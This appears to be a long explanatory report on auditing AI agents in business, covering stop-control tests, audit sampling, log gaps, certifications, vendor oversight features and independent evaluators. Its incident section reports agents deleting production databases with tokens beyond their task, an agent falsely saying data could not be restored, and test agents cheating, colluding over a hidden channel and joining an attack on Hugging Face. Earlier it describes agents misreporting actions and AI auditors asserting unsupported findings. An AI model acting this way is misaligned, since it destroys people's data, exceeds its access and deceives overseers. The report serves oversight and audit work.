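To test the stop control, the auditor starts a harmless run on test data and asks the person on duty, without warning, to stop it. At least one test should take place at night. The auditor measures the time until the last action in the finance system's log, not until a screen shows the agent as disabled. The test fails if the agent drafts anything after the screen shows it as disabled, for example with a token that still works, or if the next email starts it again. It also fails if the person on duty can't find the control or lacks permission to use it. The finance system's records are more reliable evidence than the agent's own reports. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which tests reports of agent incidents, likewise judges harm from the state of the affected system because agents misreport their own actions.

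To find unapproved changes, the auditor lists every combination of model version, instructions and tools that appears in the year's traces and matches each to an approval. If the traces contain five combinations and the company has four approvals, someone made a change outside the process. A model card, the developer's description of a model, doesn't prove which model ran because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, it offers no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches the description. The model name returned with each response is better evidence, though it depends on the provider's honesty.

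The auditor should also look for changes the company has made that have not reached the agent, such as the delayed policy update in Guda and colleagues' lending deployment.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor tests 59 randomly chosen payments and finds nothing wrong. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of a clean sample of *n* payments would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 5%, that is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A clean sample would be unlikely if 5% or more of the payments were bad, so auditors call 5% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For a bound of 1%, the auditor needs about 299 clean payments, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean payments gives a good approximation of the bound.

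| Payments tested | Failures found | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Work at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 20 hours |
| 59 | 1 | 7.8% | 20 hours |
| 93 | 1 | 5% | 31 hours |
| 299 | 0 | 1% | 100 hours |

A payment with missing records should count as a failure. If the auditor replaced it with one that is easier to trace, the sample would contain only well-documented payments.

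A 5% bound may also be too weak. If the agent drafts 20,000 payments a year, up to 1,000 could be bad. Fraud is most likely in payments to changed bank accounts. If only 400 of the 20,000 are of this kind, a random sample of 59 from all the payments would include about one of them, so the auditor should take a separate sample of 59 from the 400.

The calculation assumes that the same agent did all the work. Of 59 payments spread evenly over a year, about five come from the last month. If the company switched models at the start of that month, only those five payments are evidence about the new model, and if all five are clean, the upper bound is 45%.

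Failures can also come in clusters. One bad instruction might affect every payment for a morning. If the auditor saves time by taking all 59 payments from six mornings, the sample may be worth little more than six independent observations, which give an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate. Choosing each payment at random from the whole year avoids this, but the result is still an average, so a failure rate of 5% could mean that every payment was wrong for 18 days.

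A year of real payments may include no forged invoices, so the auditor should also send forged ones to a test copy of the agent, and run each one many times. An agent that accepts a forged invoice in one run out of ten has a 35% chance of passing ten tests in a row. The auditor needs 29 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the agent accepts that forgery less than 10% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to vendors' test results. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that checks agents' tool calls before they run, blocked all 48 attacks in a test. Even if those attacks were a random sample of real ones, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 6%. The testers chose the attacks, so the true rate for new kinds of attack could be higher.

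### Actions missing from every log

These bounds apply only to payments the auditor could have picked, so they don't cover payments missing from the logs. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed recorded agent sessions, with more than 300 actions in each run, while shutting down and restarting the components that forward log entries. On average, 6.8% of actions were in no log, and the agents' own log was incomplete in all 277 runs analysed. The outages were deliberate, so the figure doesn't predict losses in an ordinary company. But if 6.8% of a company's payments were missing from the auditor's list and all of them were bad, the bound from 59 clean payments would rise from 5% to about 11%.

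Theodoro estimates the number of missing actions with capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose the traces contain 900 actions and the business systems show the results of 600, with 540 in both:

- Share of the 600 that the traces caught: 540 ÷ 600 = 90%
- Estimated total: 900 ÷ 90% = 1,000
- Actions in at least one record: 900 + 600 − 540 = 960
- Estimated actions in neither: 1,000 − 960 = 40

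The method's 95% range contained the true total in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults. Counting those as misses lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. The runs also reused the same recorded sessions, so they weren't fully independent.

The estimate works only if the records lose entries for different reasons. Without the record of changes in the business systems, the range contained the true total in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outages had removed entries from both of the other logs. In a simulation where the logs lost 20% more of the actions that left no visible result, the range contained the true total only 19% of the time but was barely wider than before, so its width gave no warning of the error. An auditor therefore has to check how the company collects its logs before trusting the estimate.

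### Attempts to reconstruct what agents did

There is very little evidence on how often investigators can reconstruct an agent's actions from a company's real logs. The closest evidence comes from the lending deployment, where Guda and colleagues report that internal audit could reconstruct the full chain of tool calls for any case after the builders added a case number to every call. They don't report how many cases the auditors tried.

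The other studies used test systems. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) examined eight attacks on five agent applications. In one, someone planted false information in a research agent's document collection. The agent's log pointed to the collection, but the false text could have entered at any of 1,518 places in the program. An analyst found the entry point in all eight cases using a tool that connects the program's code to the agent's activities. The tool needs the source code and some labels from the developers, and it covers only agents whose steps are fixed in advance. It would not help with `invoice-agent`, which chooses its own steps, or with most purchased agents.

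Nian and colleagues describe a way to identify which agent wrote a text without using logs. Each agent's software slightly adjusts the model's choice of words to leave a hidden statistical signal. Investigators with the key could attribute 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, the method scored only 21.5% to 24.5% at the level of whole agents, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. The method helps show which agent wrote "details are fine", but it can't show whether anyone followed the payment rules.

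*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the personal assistant OpenClaw, warns that the model's unpredictability also affects which traces an agent leaves. An investigator who repeats a task may not get the same files and log entries.

### Using AI to audit AI

An AI model can read thousands of traces in the time an auditor takes to read one. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 64 saved actions by agents in a simulated bank. For example, if an agent had transferred money and cited "in-3" as its source, the models had to find which earlier records contained the account number and which record the agent had cited.

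Claude Sonnet 4.6 found every record that contained the value. But in 28 cases, identifying the record the agent had cited required a table linking labels such as "in-3" to records, which the researchers had withheld. The correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient, yet Sonnet made an unsupported claim in 26 of these cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 21. Sonnet guessed right in 22 cases and Luna in 12, so a test that checked only whether answers were correct would have missed the problem. With the table, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21.

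A second AI auditor would not have fixed this. In 11 cases, both models made the same unsupported guess and happened to be right, so an auditor who treated their agreement as confirmation would have accepted 11 findings without evidence. If two AI auditors each miss 10% of bad payments, together they will miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they have the same blind spot. Models from different developers may still share blind spots, as these two did.

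Yun and colleagues also wrote a simple program that matched values and looked up labels by fixed rules. It was correct in all 64 cases, with and without the table. An auditor should therefore use ordinary programs for questions with exact answers, such as whether the account paid matches the supplier file, and keep AI for work that requires reading, such as finding emails written to give an agent instructions.

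AI has done well on a related task, investigating security alerts rather than agents' actions, at a much larger scale. *SherAgent* (2026) describes an AI system that investigated 53,849 real security alerts at a company. People checked 980 of its investigations and found that more than 96% were correct. An older tool had reported a high success rate for itself, but a manual audit confirmed only 64.7%, so people should check a random sample of the AI auditor's results, including payments it passed. They can also add known bad payments to its workload and count how many it finds.

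### What reports and certificates cover

Maria's employer can't send its own auditors into every vendor, so it will often rely on a report or certificate that the vendor provides.

| | SOC 2 report | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | AIUC-1 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | A vendor's general controls, such as security | How an organization manages AI | Controls on a particular agent, and the agent's behaviour in tests |
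| Who sets the criteria | The US accountants' institute, AICPA | The standards bodies ISO and IEC | AIUC, a start-up |
| Who does the work | An accounting firm | A certification body | AIUC runs the tests, and an auditor reviews the evidence |
| Who pays | The vendor | The organization that wants the certificate | The vendor |
| Main omission | Risks specific to agents | The behaviour of any particular agent | Anything outside the scope the vendor chose |

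A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Neither normally shows whether an agent accepts a forged bank account. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is mainly evidence that an organization has processes for managing AI. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates.

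AIUC-1, a standard launched in 2025, includes tests of an agent's behaviour. Schellman, the first firm authorized to audit against it, says in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that the process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC helps the applicant find and close gaps, then attacks the agent with methods such as prompt injection, and an auditor reviews the evidence afterwards. Schellman describes itself as an independent assessor that does no consulting on these audits. The certification body BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* similarly combines testing and audit. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the standard also requires logs of an agent's actions and outputs "where permitted". These logs should help with later investigations.

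Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* raises a serious concern about incentives. AIUC writes the criteria, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified unsafe agents. That risk gives AIUC a reason to avoid large insured losses, but less reason to prevent harm that its policies don't cover.

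Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Documents alone can be enough to pass some controls on safety and harm to society. Maria's employer has to test for itself whether its own manager compares bank accounts before approving a payment, because none of these certificates covers that.

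### Guidance for internal auditors

Professional bodies and accounting firms have begun to publish advice on agents, but much of it concerns preparation or auditors' own use of AI rather than how to audit an agent. The IIA's *Agentic AI* (2026), a June webinar sponsored by the software companies Optro and Workiva, encouraged auditors to start preparing even if agents were not in that year's audit plan. In August, IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) announced new tools to support the institute's AI framework. Protiviti (2025), a consultancy, published a paper on how AI agents can help internal auditors.

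KPMG (2026) recommends real-time monitoring over retrospective auditing and says companies should appoint "entitlement gatekeepers" for agents. Monitoring can stop a payment that an audit would find only months later, but someone still has to test whether the monitoring works.

KPMG also wants internal audit to take part from the design phase. Auditors could then ask for a field such as "supplier called by" before an agent goes live, avoiding the kind of retrofit the lending deployment needed. To stay independent, auditors should leave the design decisions to finance and the developers.

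## How do the large vendors' public practices compare?

Maria's employer can send forged invoices to a test copy of its agent, but it can't look inside the products that the agent runs on, so it depends largely on what the vendors publish about them. The broadest comparison is the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields of information for each of 30 products. They used public documents, websites, demonstrations and corrections from the companies, with information up to 31 December 2025, but did not test how the agents behave. The companies had four weeks to correct mistakes, and only four companies sent substantive comments.

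### What the Index found

Some of the fields show how well an outsider could inspect or stop an agent:

| Finding | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed trace of actions, with the model's written reasoning | 10 |
| Summary of the reasoning, without a detailed trace of tool calls | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
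| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety fields across the 30 products. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these, or 56%, compared with 17% of all fields. Enterprise products, which are the most likely to handle a company's supplier payments, had 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat products such as ChatGPT.

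An empty field doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, because a vendor may run tests and show the results only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. But a company that hasn't seen those results can't use them to choose a product.

The figure for traces may also make the products look easier to audit than they are, because it does not show how many of the ten keep traces for as many months as an auditor may need.

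HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx, n8n and Alibaba's MobileAgent could run on their own but had no documented way to stop them. On some enterprise platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. If a company used such a platform, stopping its invoice agent could also stop the agent that answers customers, so the person on duty at night might hesitate to do it.

Only Claude, ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI's programming agent) had documented third-party testing. All three come from companies that develop their own models. Enterprise platforms mostly treated safety as compliance and data security, so they published certificates but few tests of what their agents do.

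### HubSpot's Breeze agents

HubSpot sells software for managing customer relationships. A business creates a Breeze agent by filling in fields in a prompt template, and HubSpot's software picks the model, which is always one of OpenAI's. Actions need a person's approval by default. But a business can set an agent to start when a record changes, and the agent may then work in the background without approval.

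Suppose a Breeze agent at Maria's employer replaces a customer's correct billing address with a wrong one. The employer knows what its staff typed into the template and can look up the right address. HubSpot knows how its software combined that text with the rest of the template, but it may only partly know how the business uses the agent. Neither company can examine how OpenAI's model arrived at the change. If they disagree about the cause, each can blame a part of the system it doesn't control.

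According to Staufer and colleagues, the security firm PacketLabs carried out a penetration test of HubSpot, meaning that it tried to break into the system, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. A customer therefore can't tell from HubSpot's public documents whether the testers tried to mislead an agent with text in a customer record.

Staufer and colleagues warn that documents describing only the model may falsely reassure buyers and regulators. An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and instructions. They found safety documents about the agent itself, rather than its model, for only four products: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

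### Microsoft, Google and Amazon in December 2026

The large platforms have changed considerably since the Index's cut-off date. Microsoft launched Agent 365 in May 2026. Google made its agent identities, gateway and registry generally available on 29 July (Clark, 2026, *What's new in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*).

In this table, GA means generally available. "Not checked" leaves open whether the vendor documents the point.

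| Question | Microsoft (Entra and Agent 365) | Google (Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform) | Amazon (AgentCore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does every agent get its own identity? | Yes (GA), except some older agents | Yes (GA) | Yes |
| Does the log name both agent and user? | Yes, in an outside test of one email | The governance overview mentions auditing by agent identity, but not the user's name | Yes, according to the documentation |
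| What do the records cover? | Sign-ins and directory changes; on supported platforms, also requests, tool calls and outcomes | Calls through the gateway, and traces of reasoning and tool use | Operations of the identity service, with their context |
| How long do records last, and can customers export them? | 30 days of Entra activity with a premium licence; export to Azure Monitor | Not checked | Not checked |
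| Does management reach agents elsewhere? | Yes, on 11 other vendors' platforms (preview) | Yes, on some systems outside Google Cloud (limited preview) | Yes, identities also cover agents that customers host themselves |
| What stops an agent? | Disabling its identity or blueprint | Withdrawing its access rules blocks calls through the gateway; the overview describes no separate stop control | Not checked |
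| What is left to the customer? | Connecting platforms, choosing sponsors and setting policies | Registering tools, writing access rules and setting up the gateway | Connecting outside services and choosing how agents sign in to them |

All three vendors now offer an alternative to the shared service account, but their promises about logs need closer reading. AWS says every action by an enterprise automation agent is logged with the agent's identity and any associated user context, "providing complete traceability". But when an agent uses Maria's credentials, Amazon's log and the finance system's log could differ on who drafted the payment. A buyer should ask which system's log the promise covers.

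Google Cloud's gateway enforces access rules, and customers can also write rules in ordinary language, for example to prevent an unsafe combination of tools. Maria's employer could forbid an agent from changing a supplier's bank details and then paying that supplier. The company would have to test how reliably Google's software applies such a rule, since "change" and "pay" may cover dozens of operations in a finance system.

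The protection depends on how much of the setup a customer finishes. Google Cloud recommends six steps: create the identities, register the tools, write access rules, set up content filters, add the plain-language rules and deploy the gateway. A company that stopped after the second step would have a catalogue of agents and tools but no gateway to enforce it.

Microsoft's records of an agent depend on the platform it runs on. On supported platforms, Microsoft says, administrators can see what someone asked the agent to do, what it did, which models, tools or other agents it called, and whether it succeeded. The records would show that `invoice-agent` consulted `bank-check` before it drafted the £8,400 payment. They would probably also mark the draft as a success, because the finance system accepted it. The same list can include one agent with a full history and another with little more than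 a name and an owner.

A short retention period, such as the Payables Agent's 20 days for prompts, can rule out an otherwise suitable product. A buyer should ask how long sign-in records, traces and prompts are each kept, because a vendor may quote only the longest period.

### Salesforce, ServiceNow, OpenAI and Anthropic

The Index and Microsoft's announcement provide only some of the same information about the other large vendors. Agents from Salesforce, ServiceNow, OpenAI and Anthropic can receive an Entra identity through the preview Microsoft announced in November, but that identity doesn't determine what Salesforce or ServiceNow writes in its own log when an agent changes a record.

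Staufer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, Salesforce and OpenAI generally offered guardrails as optional modules in Salesforce's platform and OpenAI's AgentKit, and published little about built-in protections. Because the modules are optional, two customers can buy the same product and run agents with very different safeguards. An auditor therefore has to check the customer's settings as well as the vendor's documentation.

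OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the Index that signed its web requests cryptographically. The signature lets a website confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent. This is useful if a supplier disputes an order placed through its website, but the company that placed the order still needs its own record of which employee asked for it.

Claude Code was the only product with public information in all eight safety fields. Anthropic has also published error rates for the software that checks Claude Code's actions, including the share of unwanted actions it missed. This miss rate is especially useful to customers because it helps them decide which actions a person still needs to check. However, the figures apply to programming, so they are weak evidence of how well a similar check would protect supplier payments.

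### What outsiders have confirmed

Most of the vendor table is based on the vendors' own descriptions of their products. The best outside evidence is about Microsoft, and it is mixed. In tests in May, Graeber found that Entra's logs named both the agent and the user for an email, but did not show that an agent had changed a password.

Google makes a larger claim. Clark writes that Agent Identity provides "non-repudiable auditing of all agent actions", meaning that nobody could credibly deny an action afterwards. The certificates are good evidence of which agent made a call that used them, but they can't show which agent called an outside service that accepts only a shared API key. "All" is therefore too strong for a company whose agents make such calls.

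The customers quoted in the same announcement are positive but report no test results. Commerzbank was still evaluating the registry and gateway, and the health software company WellSky was deploying the registry. An employee of the retailer Best Buy described past trouble with service accounts that had no clear owner and said Agent Identity makes it clear who is responsible. None of them reports having an investigator use the records to find out what an agent had done.

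A buyer could run that test during a trial period, with the same task on each platform:

1. Have one agent draft a payment for a named test user after consulting a second agent.
2. Disable the first agent while it is working, and time how long the finance system continues to accept its calls.
3. Wait 35 days.
4. Give the remaining records to someone who was not involved, and ask who requested the payment, what each agent read and who approved it.

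Waiting 35 days would reveal short retention periods that a first-day demonstration would miss. The result would apply only to the configuration the buyer tested, but it would be much better evidence than a feature list.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Model developers have begun to let outsiders in for a different kind of examination. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

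Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to the safety of its models, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Evaluators can examine this material and publish their conclusions about the risks. They should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but it gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

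Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that under the new arrangement, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Under the stricter terms of an earlier review, Anthropic could veto publication and redact anything, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing and the METR reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they based the review solely on an internal report that Anthropic wrote.

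METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This investigation went deeper, but outsiders can check the report less easily because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

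A British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter dated 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the missing material because it was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

The right to publish a conclusion is therefore of limited use to readers, since they may have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. METR's right to report the redactions still helps, because without it readers might assume that a weak published argument included all the evidence METR had found.

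### OpenAI's four assessors

A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it plans to publish | Particular limits |
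|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, including questions it could not assess | Restricted use of what employees say |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A report on released models | No published results on internal-only models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), including failures that existing tests missed | Its assessment | Access to the records of that run |
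| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Lessons as the work progresses | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

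If an employee told Apollo that a manager had ignored a failed safety test, Apollo would need documents or test results to publish the claim without OpenAI's help. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also makes the employee's account useless to the public when only employees know what happened.

Several researchers say that the programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial, which might deter employees with complaints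 about the company.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. But Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees with the criticism about access. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the six-week project as not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

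Transluce's terms do include some strong protections. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. It will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee will receive even bad results that are redacted from the public report.

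### What evaluators of a developer can tell a customer

If METR found that a model often reports success when it has failed, Maria's employer would have good reason to distrust the answer "details are fine". The employer might choose another model, or require a phone call before every payment to a new account. But no evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI will examine the employer's supplier file, the permissions of `invoice-agent` or the manager who approved 31 drafts in a morning.

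The timing also limits what customers learn. An internal-only model that Transluce examines in December might reach customers in the spring, but Transluce could not publish its results while the restriction applied. Customers may also keep using a model long after its developer has stopped studying it.

METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer to examining agents at work. It assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, but could redact non-public information or withdraw. Because each developer was also the deployer, METR could study the model and its use together. An ordinary business would have to commission its own examination and usually couldn't give the examiner access to the model's training.

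### Should one vendor manage every company's agents?

Microsoft wants customers to manage all their agents, including those from its competitors, through Agent 365. It makes a reasonable argument for this with the example of a company whose sales, data and software teams each build agents on a different vendor's platform. Without a central view, security staff would have to check several consoles to learn which agents are running.

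The difference between one complete registry and separate consoles is greatest in an emergency. Suppose an alert shows a stream of suspicious payments, but the person on duty doesn't know which of five platforms the agent runs on. If each console takes four minutes to search, finding the agent could take 20 minutes. An agent that drafts a payment every 14 seconds could create about 85 more in that time. With one complete registry, the search might take four minutes, during which the agent could create about 17. The faster search prevents these extra payments only if the central console can also stop the agent, which depends on the platform.

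A central system also creates a common point of failure. Staufer and colleagues argue that an outage, a price rise or a change that makes a model less safe can harm all the products that share it. The same reasoning applies to a shared management console. If every agent needs an Entra identity to work, an Entra outage could stop them all, and an intruder with an administrator's account could reach agents on many platforms. If agents can work without Entra, the company avoids much of that danger, but disabling their Entra identities may not stop them.

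Microsoft also has a conflict of interest, because it sells agents that compete with the ones it would manage. It is adding risk ratings for agents and a business analytics service that shows where spending on AI delivers value. A customer could use both to decide whether to keep a Salesforce agent or replace it with a Microsoft one. Even if Microsoft treats every vendor fairly, it will often have fuller data about its own agents, so a competitor's agent might look riskier only because its records are incomplete.

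The activity records could also show Microsoft what its customers ask competitors' agents to do. The contract determines whether Microsoft may use that information to improve its own products, so customers should check the terms before they connect a platform. Competitors also have a conflict of interest. Salesforce, for example, has little reason to give Microsoft's console more control over Agentforce than customers demand, and it could claim that a limit it chose for commercial reasons is technical.

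These incentives don't show that any vendor has behaved badly. An identity company that sells no agents would avoid the most direct conflict of interest, but its customers would depend on it in the same way.

For a company with agents on several platforms, a central registry is probably worth having, as long as it isn't the only record or the only way to stop an agent. Someone should keep administrator access to each original platform and practise using it. The company should also export the records to storage that the managing vendor doesn't control, and regularly compare the registry's inventory with each platform's own. For example, if Salesforce lists 43 agents and Agent 365 shows only 40 from Salesforce, someone needs to identify the missing three.

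## When agents caused harm, who noticed and what did the records show?

Six cases from 2025 and 2026 show how companies' controls worked when an agent, or someone using an agent's credentials, caused harm. Four involved live business systems. The other two happened during security tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the developers had told agents to attack practice targets and had turned off some of the usual safeguards.

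### Stolen tokens from a chat agent

Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Drift held OAuth tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts, and in 2025 an intruder stole them. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used the tokens to copy data from about 8 August until at least 18 August. Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News (2025).

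None of these actions came from an AI model. The intruder needed only the tokens, because Salesforce accepted them from computers unrelated to Drift.

One of the victims, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline:

- **12 August:** The intruder logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen Drift credential.
- **13–16 August:** The intruder explores the account and counts the support cases in it.
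- **17 August:** The intruder copies the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deletes the record of the export job.
- **20 August:** Salesloft cancels Drift's connections to Salesforce for all customers. Cloudflare does not yet know that this concerns it.
- **23 August:** Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare.

Cloudflare therefore learned of the intrusion from its vendors, 11 days after the first login. Salesloft had missed earlier signs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that investigators traced the intruder's activity at the company back to March.

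Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from logs the intruder had not altered, even though the main evidence, the export job, had been deleted. The export took three minutes, too little time for anyone to review and stop it. But the intruder had been in the account for more than four days by then, so an alert about a login from an unfamiliar address could have come in time.

Cloudflare accepted responsibility for its choice of tools and apologized to its customers. It found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, although it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. It also disconnected every outside service from Salesforce and began changing their credentials weekly. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not said how the intruder got into its systems or why the company kept the tokens where it did.

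### Coding agents that deleted live databases

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any changes but evidently did not block the agent's access to the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data.

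Lemkin discovered the loss while working with the agent. It wrongly told him that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back, but he recovered it himself. A user who believed the agent might have given up on the data.

Masad called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its recovery tools and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. According to NDTV, Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation into what had happened.

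A similar case in April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and the hosting platform published accounts. PocketOS makes software for running car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an agent working in a test environment ran into a credential problem. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting platform. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database in nine seconds.

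PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. In a post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's software treated the agent's request like one from any other program with a valid token.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage. On the Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the full database; the deletion had only made the newer backups look unavailable.

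Crane blamed Cursor, whose advertised safeguards had not stopped the agent, and Railway, which let a single request destroy a database without confirmation. He also contacted lawyers. Crane says every Railway token had full powers, while Railway's Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, this token could do far more than manage domains. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out a deletion requested by a program, as it already did for deletions from its dashboard.

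Crane also published a list of the rules the agent broke, which the model wrote afterwards in answer to his question. He calls it the agent's confession, but the deletion is better evidence than the confession for his broader argument that written instructions can't be the only safeguard.

### A disputed outage at Amazon

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that engineers at AWS had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system customers used. According to Reuters, the newspaper said that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" the previous December, causing a 13-hour interruption. The Decoder says the account came from four people familiar with the matter.

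Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said it could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected one cost-management service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Kiro by default asks for permission before any action.

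These accounts of the December event are compatible. The agent could have chosen to make the deletion, and an access role with too many permissions could have allowed it. Amazon's statement doesn't include a trace of the run or the role's permissions. Without these, an outsider can't tell whether an engineer approved the deletion or had switched off Kiro's requests for approval.

According to The Decoder, a senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that there had been at least two such outages and that they were "entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim of a second event affecting AWS is "entirely false", so only the December one is confirmed. Amazon now requires a colleague to review access to production systems, which should help whether a person or an agent is making changes.

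### About 700 agents in one attack

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. They looked for ways to cheat, and some found an internal system that let them exchange messages.

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had used this system to share more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

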